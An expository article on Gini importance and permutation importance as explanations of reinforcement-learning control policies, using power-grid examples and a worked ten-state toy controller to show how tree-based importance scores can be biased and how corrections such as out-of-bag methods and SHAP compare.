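# Permutation importance and Gini importance as explanations of learned control policies

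## What does a feature importance score say about a learned control policy?

Permutation importance and Gini importance rank a trained model's inputs by how much the model relies on them. Both come from work on tree-based models. *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025) traces Gini importance, also called mean decrease in impurity, to Breiman and colleagues in 1984 and permutation importance to Breiman in 2001, and calls them the most common global importance measures for random forests. Researchers now also apply them to controllers that learn by trial and error to choose actions based on measurements of a physical or simulated system.

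A learned controller is often a neural network with many thousands of weights, which don't explain its actions to the person responsible for them. An engineer can at least question a list of input measurements ranked by importance. But two such lists can disagree. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) ranked the inputs of a neural controller and of the decision tree that copied it, and different kinds of measurement ranked highest for each. We need to know what the scores mean to tell whether this difference comes from the controllers or from how importance was measured.

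### From observations to actions

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding it. At each step the controller receives an *observation vector*, a list of numbers such as the current in every power line or the position of every switch. Each entry in this vector is a feature. The controller then picks an *action*, and the system changes, partly in response, and returns a *reward*, a number that is high when things go well. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, distinguishes the state of a system, which is complete, from an observation, which may leave things out, but notes that the usual notation sometimes uses one in place of the other.

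A *policy* is the rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. It may be deterministic, so that the same observation always yields the same action, or stochastic, so that the observation fixes only the probability of each action. Learning aims at a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum of the rewards over a run:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Every action affects the states that follow it, so a poor action may leave the immediate reward unchanged but greatly reduce the reward an hour later.

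*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a widely used method for training a neural network policy. The current policy collects data for a while, then an optimiser makes several passes over the data and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A clipping rule discourages large updates by removing any gain in the training objective from moving an action's probability further once it has moved too far from its old value (20 per cent either way, in the setting that scored best in the paper's tests).

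Where the actions form a finite list, the network ends in one number $z_a$ for each action $a$, and a function known as the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, given the observation $o$:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

A PPO policy can run by sampling an action from its probabilities or by always taking the most probable action, the *argmax*, and the choice affects what counts as a change of action. Suppose the two actions are switch and hold, and a disturbed measurement lowers the probability of switching from 0.9 to 0.6. The argmax is still switch, but a controller that samples would hold four times as often, because the probability of holding rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

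### Trees, forests and students

A *decision tree* chooses an action through a sequence of threshold tests. One test might compare the current in a certain line with a fixed value, and the result determines which test comes next, until the path ends in a leaf that holds an action. A person can follow a small tree on paper. A *random forest* combines the outputs of many trees, each trained on a randomly varied version of the data. Dmitruka and Freivalds note that pooling the outputs makes the result more robust but harder to interpret directly.

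Standard algorithms for growing trees need examples labelled with correct answers, but reinforcement learning supplies only rewards. *Distillation* solves this by recording the states and actions of a trained neural policy, the *teacher*, and using an ordinary tree algorithm to fit a *student* that reproduces those actions. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) describes the main variants. Behavioural cloning uses a fixed set of recorded pairs. DAgger and VIPER, whose student is a decision tree, query the teacher for its actions in the states that the student reaches, which limits how small errors compound. Unlike behavioural cloning, both need continued access to the teacher.

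The student is a separate policy, and it may compute its actions from different inputs than the teacher even if the two choose the same action in nearly every state. A ranking of the student's features therefore primarily describes the student.

### One number per feature

An importance score is *local* when it concerns a single decision and *global* when it concerns the whole model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) draws this distinction and also separates methods that need access to a model's internals from methods that work on any model. Gini importance needs the internals of a tree, while permutation importance needs only a model's outputs. Both are global in their usual form, so a policy with fifty features gets fifty scores, each an average over many states.

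An average importance score can hide a feature that matters only in rare states. If an alarm signal can change the action in only one state out of fifty, and the score is the share of states in which the action changes, the alarm cannot score above 0.02, even if that change prevents a grid failure. The choice of states matters just as much, because the same alarm could rank first in a data set made up of emergencies.

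The score also describes the model rather than the world. *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that a feature of low importance to a bad model could be very important to a good one. If a grid controller never learned to use a voltage reading, that reading will score zero. The score is correct for that controller, but it is not evidence that voltage is irrelevant to running a grid.

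*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possible targets of an analysis: one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the process that generated the data. The difference between the first two matters in practice for a controller. Two PPO runs with different random seeds can produce policies that use different measurements, so ranking features for PPO in general, rather than for one trained network, requires training several times. *xplainfi* adds that importance does not imply a causal effect of the feature on the target. A policy's inputs do cause its output, since changing a reading may change the action the network computes, but this does not establish a causal effect on the grid. A line's loading can strongly influence the controller's choice even if relieving that line would not prevent a blackout.

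Describing the model rather than the data is not always a fault in a score. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) treat the choice between the two as central to a dispute over Shapley values, a related family of scores that divide a model's output among its inputs by a rule from game theory. They argue that the right choice depends on the application. Someone auditing a controller before it goes into service presumably wants a score that describes the model.

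### Three questions about the same policy

Even for one fixed policy, an input's importance can mean several things. Readers of importance rankings easily confuse three of them: whether the input changes the action, whether the return depends on it, and whether a tree used it during fitting.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives an example of a feature that affects an agent's action but not its return. An agent crossing a city reaches a junction where left and right both lead to its destination by a shortest route. Its policy is to turn left if it observes a road sign and right otherwise. A measure of influence on the action should therefore give the sign a high score, even though the sign adds nothing to the agent's performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and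 Şimşek, 2025) calls the two things to be explained *behaviour* and *outcomes*, and criticises earlier applications for often leaving unclear which one they were explaining.

The opposite case, an alarm that changes few actions but decides whether the run survives, is more worrying for anyone who runs a grid. To find such an alarm, an analyst has to measure the *closed-loop return*, the total reward when the policy runs the system and its actions affect later states. Recorded states are not enough, because a changed action leads to states that the recording may not contain. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) tests the effects of features on both actions and outcomes in neural treatment policies. Its permutation measure records how the selected actions change when a feature's values are permuted. Its feature pruning cuts an input's connections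 into the network to show how far the modelled probability of survival falls.

PPO implementations commonly also train a value function, which estimates the return still to come. Ranking that function's inputs answers neither question. Beechey and colleagues use noughts and crosses to show why. Against an opponent that makes no mistakes, an optimal player always draws, so the optimal value function predicts a draw whatever the board looks like. Every square therefore receives a score of zero, including the two that determine where the player must block.

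Gini importance measures how much each feature helped to fit a decision tree. The training algorithm chooses tests that separate the training examples by label, and a feature's score comes from the improvement in separation that its tests produce. A feature can gain score this way without affecting any action. For example, 100 training states might reach one point in the tree, 80 labelled "switch" and 20 labelled "hold". A test on some feature sends 50 of the "switch" states one way and the other 30, with all 20 "hold" states, the other way. The labels are now better separated, so the feature's score rises. But if the tree stops growing there, both leaves give the majority label, "switch", and the test does not change what the controller does. Gini importance does not apply to a neural network, which has no such tests.

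One way to distinguish these meanings is to ask what a score of zero would mean. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) takes this approach to feature importance in general. For the action, zero should mean that the policy's choice stays the same whatever value the feature takes. For the return, it should mean that disturbing the feature while the policy runs does not lower the return. For the fitting of a tree, it means that the algorithm gained nothing from testing the feature. *Null importance* concludes that analysts should not substitute one method for another, or benchmark them against each other, unless the methods are known to share the same notion of irrelevance. Taken strictly, this means that a difference between a Gini ranking and a permutation ranking cannot be read as a difference between two policies.

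### Ten states and two observations

A toy controller with two observations of one power line is small enough to check by hand. *Bus* is the busbar (a shared conductor inside a substation) that the line connects to, either 1 or 2. *Loading* is the current in the line divided by the line's thermal limit, recorded here as low or high. The controller can switch the line to the other busbar or leave it where it is. Its record contains ten states.

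| Number of states | Bus | Loading | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | high | switch |
| 1 | 2 | low | switch |
| 1 | 1 | high | switch |
| 4 | 1 | low | hold |

The policy switches if the bus is 2 or the loading is high, so it switches in six states and holds in four.

The rule gives no reason to consider one observation more important than the other. Swapping "bus 2" and "high loading" throughout leaves both the rule and the counts in the table unchanged. Changing one observation at a time also gives no reason to prefer either. The bus decides the action only in the five states with low loading, because the controller always switches when the loading is high. Likewise, the loading decides the action only in the five states with bus 1. In the four states with bus 2 and high loading, changing either observation alone has no effect, but changing both at once changes the action to hold.

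The observations also overlap, indicating the same action in eight of the ten states. Somebody who could see only the bus would guess the action correctly in nine of the ten by answering "switch" for bus 2 and "hold" for bus 1. Somebody who could see only the loading could also guess correctly in nine.

This concerns only the action. The table contains no rewards, so it doesn't show whether either observation affects the return. If needless switching did not reduce the reward, a controller that always switched might achieve the same return without using either observation. A tree that reproduces the rule has to test one observation before the other. It can test the bus first and the loading only when the bus is 1, or test the loading first and the bus only when the loading is low. Both trees choose the same action in all ten states.

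## How is Gini importance computed, and why does it belong to trees alone?

The two trees that reproduce the ten-state rule choose the same action in every state, but Gini importance ranks their observations in opposite orders. This happens because the score depends on how the training algorithm sorted the labelled examples, one test at a time.

### Impurity and its decrease

*Gini impurity* measures how mixed the labels are in a set of training examples. If a fraction $p_k$ of the examples has label $k$, the impurity of the set is

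$$H = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

The Gini impurity of a set is the probability that two random draws from it, with replacement, have different labels. A set with only one label has impurity 0, two equally common labels give 0.5, and $K$ equally common labels give $1 - 1/K$. In distillation the labels are the teacher's actions, so high impurity means the teacher's actions vary a lot among the states in the set.

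All $n$ training examples start at the top node of the tree, the root. At each node the algorithm compares the available tests and keeps the one that reduces the impurity most. A test at node $m$ sends its $n_m$ examples to a left child $l$ or a right child $r$. Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, define the decrease as

$$\Delta(m) = \frac{n_m}{n}H(m) - \frac{n_l}{n}H(l) - \frac{n_r}{n}H(r)$$

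so each node counts in proportion to the share of examples that reach it. The Gini importance of feature $j$ in a tree $T$ is the sum of the decreases over all nodes that test $j$. For a forest of $B$ trees it is the average of these sums, hence the name "mean decrease in impurity":

$$I_j(T) = \sum_{m \text{ tests } j} \Delta(m), \qquad I_j(\text{forest}) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} I_j(T_b)$$

The impurity left after one test is the starting point for the next. The scores of all features in a tree therefore add up to the root's impurity minus the impurity that remains in the leaves.

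The scikit-learn library divides each tree's scores by their total and then averages them over the forest, so the final scores sum to 1. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) follows the same order. The rescaled scores are easy to read as percentages, but they no longer show the total reduction in impurity. Suppose a teacher holds in 49 states out of 50, and an alarm perfectly identifies the one state in which it switches. The root's impurity is $1 - 0.98^2 - 0.02^2 = 0.039$, and a test on the alarm removes all of it, so the alarm's rescaled score is 1. The score would also be 1 if the teacher switched in half of all states and the alarm perfectly identified them.

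### The ten states, worked through

At the root of the toy example, six states have the label "switch" and four have "hold", which gives an impurity of $1 - 0.6^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.48$.

The tree that tests the bus first splits the ten states into two groups of five. The states with bus 2 all have the label "switch", so their impurity is 0. The states with bus 1 contain one "switch" and four "hold", so their impurity is $1 - 0.2^2 - 0.8^2 = 0.32$. This group contains half of all states, so the weighted impurity after the split is $0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.16$. The bus test therefore removes $0.48 - 0.16 = 0.32$. Testing the loading in the bus 1 group then separates the one "switch" state from the four "hold" states and removes the remaining 0.16.

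The tree that tests the loading first gives the same numbers with the observations exchanged.

| Model | Bus | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Tree that tests the bus first | 0.32 (two thirds) | 0.16 (one third) |
| Tree that tests the loading first | 0.16 (one third) | 0.32 (two thirds) |
| Forest of both trees | 0.24 (one half) | 0.24 (one half) |

One tree gives the bus twice the importance score of the loading and the other gives it half, although the rule treats the two alike. The observation that the tree tests first gets the larger score, because the first test applies to all ten states and the second to only five.

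The weighting by node size matters here. The astronomy paper *Automation of finding strong gravitational lenses in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2025) prints a formula that adds up the decreases without multiplying each by its node's share of the examples. That formula, applied literally to either tree, would give both observations 0.32. Anyone comparing Gini scores from different programs should check which formula each uses.

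The formula also gives the gain for the earlier test that changes no action. That test splits 80 "switch" and 20 "hold" states into a group of 50 "switch" states and a group of 30 "switch" and 20 "hold" states. The impurity falls from 0.32 to $0.5 \times 0.48 = 0.24$, so the feature gains 0.08. Zhou and Hooker list another measure of impurity, the share of examples that do not have the majority label. By that measure the feature gains nothing, since the majority label is wrong for 20 states both before and after the split.

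### What a neural network lacks

Every term in the formula refers to a node, the training examples that reach it and their labels. A PPO network has no such nodes. It passes all observations through layers of weighted sums and never uses a single observation to divide the training states into two groups. Zhou and Hooker describe the score as unique to tree-based methods because it adds up improvements from splits, which only trees have.

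Copying the network into a tree and giving the network the tree's scores does not solve this problem. In the ten-state example, both trees copy the same policy perfectly, but their rankings are opposite. We would have no reason to choose one ranking over the other for a network that computed this policy. Gini importance therefore belongs to a particular tree and the data used to grow it, not to a policy. Permutation importance uses only a model's outputs, so it gives both trees the same scores if the shuffles are the same.

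### Masking between correlated observations

Limits on a tree's growth, like the order of its tests, can give two equally useful observations different scores. If the toy tree is allowed only one test, and that test is on the bus, the tree matches the full policy in nine states out of ten. The bus then has a rescaled score of 1 and the loading has 0, although a single test on the loading would have done equally well. A minimum leaf size of two states has the same effect, because the second test would have to put one "switch" state in a leaf of its own.

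This is an example of *masking*, in which one of two correlated features is credited with information that both contain. The same feature can be credited consistently even when the difference between the two is tiny. If the record had an eleventh state, with bus 2, low loading and the action "switch", a first test on the bus would remove 0.317 of the impurity and a first test on the loading would remove 0.220. An algorithm that considers both observations would then always start with the bus, whose rescaled score would be 0.69. If the extra state instead had bus 1 and high loading, the loading would score 0.69, even though the policy is the same rule in both cases.

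Random forests weaken masking by considering only a random subset of the features at each node, so that each feature is sometimes considered without the one that masks it. But this can divide importance among features that carry the same information. Suppose the original record contains the bus reading twice, from two sensors that always agree, and the algorithm draws one observation at random at each node, drawing again if that observation cannot divide the states. Two thirds of the trees will start with one of the bus readings and one third with the loading. On average the loading scores 0.213 and each bus reading 0.133, so the loading appears to be the most important observation, even though the two bus readings together score 0.267. If the algorithm instead considers all three observations at every node, a single tree can assign all of the bus's importance to one sensor and none to the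 other.

Raskutti and colleagues conclude that mean decrease in impurity does not correspond to a single definition of relevance. It can reflect a feature's association with the label on its own, its association given the other features, redundancy between features, and the algorithm's choices. A zero may therefore mean that an observation is useless, or that the tree tested a near-copy of it instead. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* tries to reduce the problem during training by reweighting the examples at each node for each candidate feature before comparing the tests.

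### Features with many possible cut points

A feature with no information about the labels can still get a positive score, because one of its thresholds may separate the labels by chance. This is more likely when the algorithm has more thresholds to try. A two-valued feature, such as the bus in the toy example, can divide the states in only one way. If the ten-state record had listed the exact loading in every state, loading could have had nine possible thresholds.

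Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested how much this affects the scores. They generated data with five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one experiment the label was a coin toss unrelated to the features, so a fair measure should have given all five similar average scores. Across 1,000 data sets of 120 examples each, the average Gini importance was much higher for the continuous feature and for those with many categories. Gini importance was more biased than the other two measures they tested, permutation importance and a count of how often the trees used each feature.

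Zhou and Hooker repeated the test with 1,000 examples per data set and forests of 100 trees. All five uninformative features received positive scores. When the label was a number, the continuous feature often scored highest, but when the label was yes-or-no, the feature with 20 categories scored higher than the continuous one. When they then made the two-category feature informative, its correlation with a yes-or-no label had to exceed about 0.2 before the feature ranked as the most important.

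The same thing happens with real data. Scikit-learn's worked example *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* adds a column of random numbers to data on Titanic passengers, and the forest ranks that column among the most important features for predicting survival. The forest's accuracy is 1.000 on its training data and 0.814 on new data, so it has memorised details that do not generalise, and the random column helped it do so.

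The experiments are old, but a proof for data that mix continuous and categorical features is recent. In *Just add noise*, Li and Melikechi (2026) show that when labels are unrelated to every feature, the probability that the first test uses a continuous feature approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. With such labels, the categorical features' share of the total importance shrinks to zero in trees of limited depth whose nodes each keep a fixed share of the examples. The proof compares the largest decrease that each kind of feature can produce by chance. This decrease, multiplied by the number of examples, stays bounded for a categorical feature but grows without limit for a continuous one. The proof doesn't cover the random resampling and feature selection of a real forest, but the paper's simulations include both. With only 200 examples, ordinary forests regularly ranked all 25 continuous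 features above the 25 two-valued ones, even though five features of each kind influenced the outcome.

Power-grid observations include both continuous features, such as line loadings, and features with only a few values, such as bus assignments. Line loadings could have a high Gini score because the teacher uses them, because they have many possible split thresholds, or both.

### When the labels are sampled actions

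Randomness in the labels makes the problem worse. Distillation can introduce this randomness when the student is trained on actions sampled from a stochastic teacher, because observations cannot fully predict those actions.

Li and Melikechi work out which feature gets the credit for such noise. In their example, a numerical outcome is the sum of a continuous feature, a two-valued feature and random noise, each with the same variance. The two features contribute equally, so a fair score would be one half each. In a fully grown tree, the scores approach two thirds for the continuous feature and one third for the two-valued one. Once the tree has tested the two-valued feature, that feature is constant within each branch and cannot be tested again. All further tests must use the continuous feature, so it also gets the credit for separating the noise.

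The same effect occurs when the tree predicts a policy's actions, which are labels rather than sums. Suppose a teacher switches with probability 0.9 when the bus is 2 and with probability 0.1 when the bus is 1, and ignores the loading. Each bus appears in half of the recorded states, and every state has a slightly different loading. If the labels are sampled actions, the root's impurity is 0.5 and the bus test reduces it to 0.18. A tree grown until every leaf is pure can remove the rest only by testing the loading, which therefore receives $0.18/0.5$, or 36 per cent, of the total importance. If the labels are instead the teacher's most probable actions, one test on the bus removes all the impurity and the loading scores zero.

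The 36 per cent describes the student, not the teacher. The student learned chance variation in the sampled actions as if it followed rules, so its tests on the loading do determine its actions in some states. Anyone reporting Gini importance for a distilled policy should therefore state whether the labels were sampled actions or most probable ones.

### Why deeper trees make it worse

Tests that separate examples by chance are easier to find in small groups, and the groups shrink as a tree grows. Each test also adds its decrease in impurity, which is never negative, to its feature's unscaled score, so extending a tree can raise an uninformative feature's score but never lower it.

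Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, turned this into a bound. Let $G_0$ be the total importance of all features unrelated to the label, $d$ the maximum depth, $m$ the minimum number of examples in a leaf, $n$ the number of examples and $p$ the number of features. For some constant $C$, the expected value satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[G_0] \le C\,\frac{d \log(np)}{m}$$

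The bound assumes, among other things, that the uninformative features are independent of the informative ones. It falls quickly as the leaves get larger but rises only slowly with the number of features. If all features are categorical with a limited number of categories, $\log(np)$ becomes $\log p$, again because there are fewer cut points to choose from. In a simulation with 200 examples and one informative feature out of five, the importance of the four uninformative features dropped sharply when the researchers raised the minimum leaf size from 1 to 50, and rose when they let the trees grow from depth 1 to depth 20.

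Growing deeper trees can push the only informative feature to the bottom of the Gini ranking. Zhou and Hooker simulated ten features, only one of which carried any signal. That feature had two values, and the label was "yes" with probability 0.55 for one value and 0.45 for the other. With trees of depth 3, Gini importance gave the feature an average rank of 4.1. With trees of depth 10, it ranked last in all 100 repetitions.

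In distillation, a deeper tree may copy the teacher more closely, but chance also affects its Gini scores more. Two students of different depths can produce different feature rankings for this reason alone.

### Correcting the scores

Part of the bias comes from using the same examples to choose the tests and to score them. Each tree in a random forest usually trains on a *bootstrap sample*, drawn from the data with replacement, which leaves out about a third of the examples. These *out-of-bag* examples can serve as a check on the scores.

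Zhou and Hooker change the impurity formula to use both sets. Where the ordinary formula squares the training proportion of a label, theirs multiplies that proportion by the same label's proportion among the out-of-bag examples, $p'_k$:

$$H' = 1 - \sum_k p_k\, p'_k$$

Suppose a useless test splits an evenly mixed training group, by chance, into two halves with 60 and 40 per cent "switch". The ordinary impurity falls from 0.50 to 0.48, so the feature gains 0.02. Among the out-of-bag states, "switch" makes up 50 per cent on both sides. The modified impurity is 0.50 before the test and $1 - 0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.50$ after it, so the gain is zero. The researchers prove that a feature unrelated to the label in every region of the data has an expected score of zero.

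Li and colleagues start by rewriting Gini importance in terms of how each test on an example's path down the tree changes the predicted share of "switch". In the ten-state tree that tests the bus first, this share moves from 0.6 to 1.0 for bus 2 and from 0.6 to 0.2 for bus 1, so the bus contributes +0.4 or −0.4. A feature's score is its contribution times the label, 1 for "switch" and 0 for "hold", averaged over the ten states. The bus gets $(5 \times 0.4 - 0.4)/10 = 0.16$. The loading changes the share from 0.2 to 1.0 in the one remaining "switch" state and gets 0.08. These scores are half the Gini scores because the calculation uses variance, which is half the Gini impurity when there are two labels. The correction, MDI-oob, computes the same average over the out-of-bag examples, where changes that arose by chance no longer match the labels.

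Recomputing the ordinary impurity decrease on out-of-bag examples is not enough, because that decrease can never be negative either, so chance differences still add up. Li and colleagues tested this simple version and several others on 1,000 examples with 50 features, of which five with few possible values were informative. They measured how often a randomly chosen informative feature scored higher than a randomly chosen uninformative one, so guessing would give 0.5. The simple version reached 0.18 with deep trees. The table shows other results for predicting categories, including a test on fruit-fly genome data with artificial labels. Deep trees could have leaves of one example, and shallow trees needed at least 100 per leaf.

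| Measure | Simulated data, deep | Simulated data, shallow | Genome data, deep | Genome data, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini importance | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Correction by Zhou and Hooker | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| MDI-oob, by Li and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

On the simulated data, ordinary Gini importance did far worse than guessing when the trees were deep. Using larger leaves improved it a great deal, even without any correction.

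Another approach is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Zhou and Hooker describe a method from 2008 that adds artificial features with the same structure as the real ones but no information, and uses their scores to estimate the bias. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a faster version that takes little more time to compute than the standard score.

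Another option is to change how the trees grow. Strobl and colleagues recommended combining sampling without replacement with *cforest*, an algorithm that uses a statistical test of association to choose the feature for each split. Li and Melikechi propose a simpler change. They add a tiny random number to every categorical value before training, which gives a two-valued feature as many possible thresholds as a continuous one. They applied this to data from 306 bladder cancer patients with 425 features, including cancer stage, a known predictor of survival. Stage had a median rank of 36 in ordinary forests and 40.5 in cforest, while forests trained on the altered data usually ranked it first. Across 51 other data sets, the added noise had almost no effect on predictive accuracy.

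Gini importance still credits noise when features have equal numbers of thresholds, but it spreads that credit more evenly. If all the features are continuous and interchangeable and none has any influence, each is expected to receive an equal share of the total, whereas Zhou and Hooker's correction gives each an expected score of zero.

For a distilled policy, the out-of-bag corrections change only the student's scores, while cforest and added noise produce a different student, whose scores do not describe the tree that an operator may already be using. The out-of-bag corrections are less reliable in control, however, because consecutive states of a run are often nearly identical. An out-of-bag state may then have a close neighbour in the training sample, and chance patterns can pass the check. Zhou and Hooker note that a separate test set can replace the out-of-bag examples. For a controller,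 complete runs left out of training would make a safer test set than individual states held back from the training runs.

### Do SHAP scores share the bias?

SHAP is a widely used method for computing Shapley values. Averaging their absolute values over many examples gives a global ranking of features, which analysts often use in place of Gini importance. In its interventional form, SHAP replaces missing features with values from a reference set and uses only the model's outputs. The two ten-state trees have identical outputs, so this form of SHAP gives them identical scores, whatever the order of their tests.

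SHAP still partly favours features with many cut points. If a tree has memorised noise by splitting on a continuous feature, its outputs vary with that feature, and SHAP attributes the variation to it. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, SHAP did better than Gini importance but worse than the out-of-bag corrections, and its bias also increased with depth. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), a review of how researchers compare feature-selection methods, lists both Gini importance and SHAP among the scores affected by a forest's bias towards features with many values.

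In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested several corrections to SHAP on simulated data with 50 features, five of them informative. Ordinary SHAP scored an informative feature above an uninformative one with probability 0.82. A version based on out-of-bag examples reached 0.85, and a version that shrinks SHAP values when they disagree with values from held-out data reached 0.79. Their own method, which uses the smallest size each SHAP value could have if a few unlabelled examples were added to the leaves, reached 0.83. The experiment was repeated only five times, so these small differences do not establish which correction is best.

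SHAP can also reproduce masking when the model itself relies on one of several correlated features. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studied this in *gradient boosting*, which grows trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree uses one of two correlated features, later trees become slightly more likely to use the same feature, and the advantage accumulates. On a breast cancer data set, the agreement between SHAP rankings from repeated training was 0.376 for the usual single model, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. It rose to 0.925 when the scores of many independently trained models were averaged. The trees of a random forest do not correct one another's errors, so this particular mechanism does not arise there. For a policy distilled into boosted trees, such averaging would give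 a more stable ranking, but the ranking would describe a collection of possible students rather than the single student in control.

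## How is permutation importance computed for a policy?

Permutation importance only requires running a model again on altered inputs, so the same procedure works for a network and a tree. The first version, in Breiman's *Random Forests*, nevertheless used the structure of a forest. Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among each tree's out-of-bag examples, ran those examples down the tree again and recorded its predictions. The variable's importance was the percentage by which the forest's misclassification rate rose. In one data set, the forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error, and a forest that used only that issue did about as well as one that used all 16.

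Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made the measure independent of trees by shuffling the inputs of the whole model. They define *model reliance* with a loss $L$, a number that grows with the model's error. Let $x_j$ be the feature of interest, $x_{-j}$ the other features, $y$ the correct answer, and $x'_j$ the value of the same feature in another, independently drawn example. The reliance of model $f$ on feature $j$ is

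$$MR_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(x'_j, x_{-j}),\, y\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(x_j, x_{-j}),\, y\big)}$$

Scrambling a feature replaces its value with one that follows the feature's usual distribution but carries no information about the current example. An importance of 2 means the loss doubles when the feature is scrambled, and an importance of 1 means the loss stays the same.

Fisher and colleagues note that a difference can replace the ratio. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, point out that the ratio becomes unstable when the original loss is close to zero. This is common for policies. If the policy's own undisturbed action serves as the correct answer, the original loss is exactly zero, so only the difference can be used.

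### The procedure step by step

Suppose the record contains $n$ observation vectors $o_1, \dots, o_n$, each with a reference action $a^*_i$. One possible score is the action agreement, the share of states in which the policy chooses the reference action:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(o_i) = a^*_i\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With $s_{k,j}$ for the same score after the $k$-th shuffle of feature $j$, the permutation importance, in the form that scikit-learn uses for any model and any score, is

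$$I_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}$$

An analyst computes it as follows:

1. Record observation vectors from runs that played no part in training.
2. Query the policy on each of them and compute the baseline score $s$.
3. Shuffle the values of feature $j$ across the states and leave all other features in place.
4. Query the policy on the altered observations and compute $s_{k,j}$.
5. Restore the original values and repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh shuffles, $K$ times in all.
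6. Subtract the average of the $K$ scores from $s$, and report their standard deviation alongside the result.
7. Do the same for every other feature.

If the reference is the policy's own action on the unshuffled input, $s = 1$ and $I_j$ is the share of states in which shuffling changes the action. An analyst can also use a teacher's actions as the reference for its student, which changes the meaning of the score.

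The policy stays fixed while the feature is permuted. Another common approach is to retrain the model without the feature and compare the two models' results, but Fisher and colleagues object that this doesn't measure how much either model relies on the feature. A PPO controller retrained without line loadings might learn to use generator output instead. Its performance would show whether line loadings can be replaced, but not whether the original controller used them.

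As in the corrections to Gini importance, using held-out states avoids giving credit to a reading that only helped a student tree memorise its training labels. Shuffling such a reading on new states does not reduce accuracy on average. Fisher and colleagues prove that training data can be good enough when the sample is large and the class of models is not too complex, but an unrestricted tree is unlikely to qualify. Memorising cannot inflate a score based on the policy's own actions, because that score does not measure accuracy. Held-out runs are still preferable there because they better represent the states that the policy will encounter in service.

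### The ten states, shuffled

In the toy example, the controller switches if the bus is 2 or the loading is high. Shuffling the bus values can therefore change the action only in the five states with low loading. Half of the recorded bus values are 1 and half are 2, so each of these five states receives the opposite value with probability one half. On average, 2.5 of the ten actions change, which gives the bus an importance of 0.25. The rule and the recorded data are symmetric in the two observations, so the loading also has an importance of 0.25.

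Both trees that reproduce the rule get these permutation scores, although their Gini scores are two thirds and one third for one tree and the reverse for the other. A PPO network also gets these permutation scores if its most probable action follows the rule.

The 0.25 is an average over all possible shuffles. A single shuffle can change between zero and five actions, and the standard deviation of the score is 0.107. If an analyst shuffles each observation only once, the two scores will differ about three times in four, and one observation will then rank first by chance. With 30 shuffles per observation, the standard error of each average falls to about 0.02. This error accounts only for randomness in the shuffling, not for the choice of the ten states or variation between PPO training runs.

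For small records, Fisher and colleagues' method removes the randomness of shuffling by averaging over every pairing of one state's value with another state's remaining observations. The ten states give 90 such pairings, of which 25 change the action, so each observation scores 0.278. This is slightly higher than the 0.25 expected from random shuffles, because a shuffle leaves one state, on average, with its own value. With a thousand states the gap is negligible. However, the number of queries in the exact calculation grows with the square of the number of states. For 10,000 states it takes nearly 100 million queries per feature, against 100,000 for ten random shuffles.

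### Changes in the action

Data sets of patients or loans include the true outcomes, such as diagnoses or repayments, but a record of grid states doesn't include the correct actions, because the best action depends on rewards that arrive later. Casalicchio and colleagues reserve the term *feature importance* for methods that use the true values of the target, and call a feature's influence on the output alone a *feature effect*. By this definition, the share of actions that change when an observation is shuffled is a feature effect. It measures how much the policy's behaviour depends on that observation, regardless of whether the behaviour is good.

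Action agreement takes little compute, is easy to explain and works for any policy, but it counts every changed action equally. Suppose a run lasts 50 steps, an alarm sounds at one of them, and the policy switches when the alarm sounds and holds otherwise. Shuffling the alarm readings usually removes the switch at one step and adds one at another, so about 3.9 per cent of the actions change. A reading that only affected which of two equivalent actions the policy chose could easily score ten times as much.

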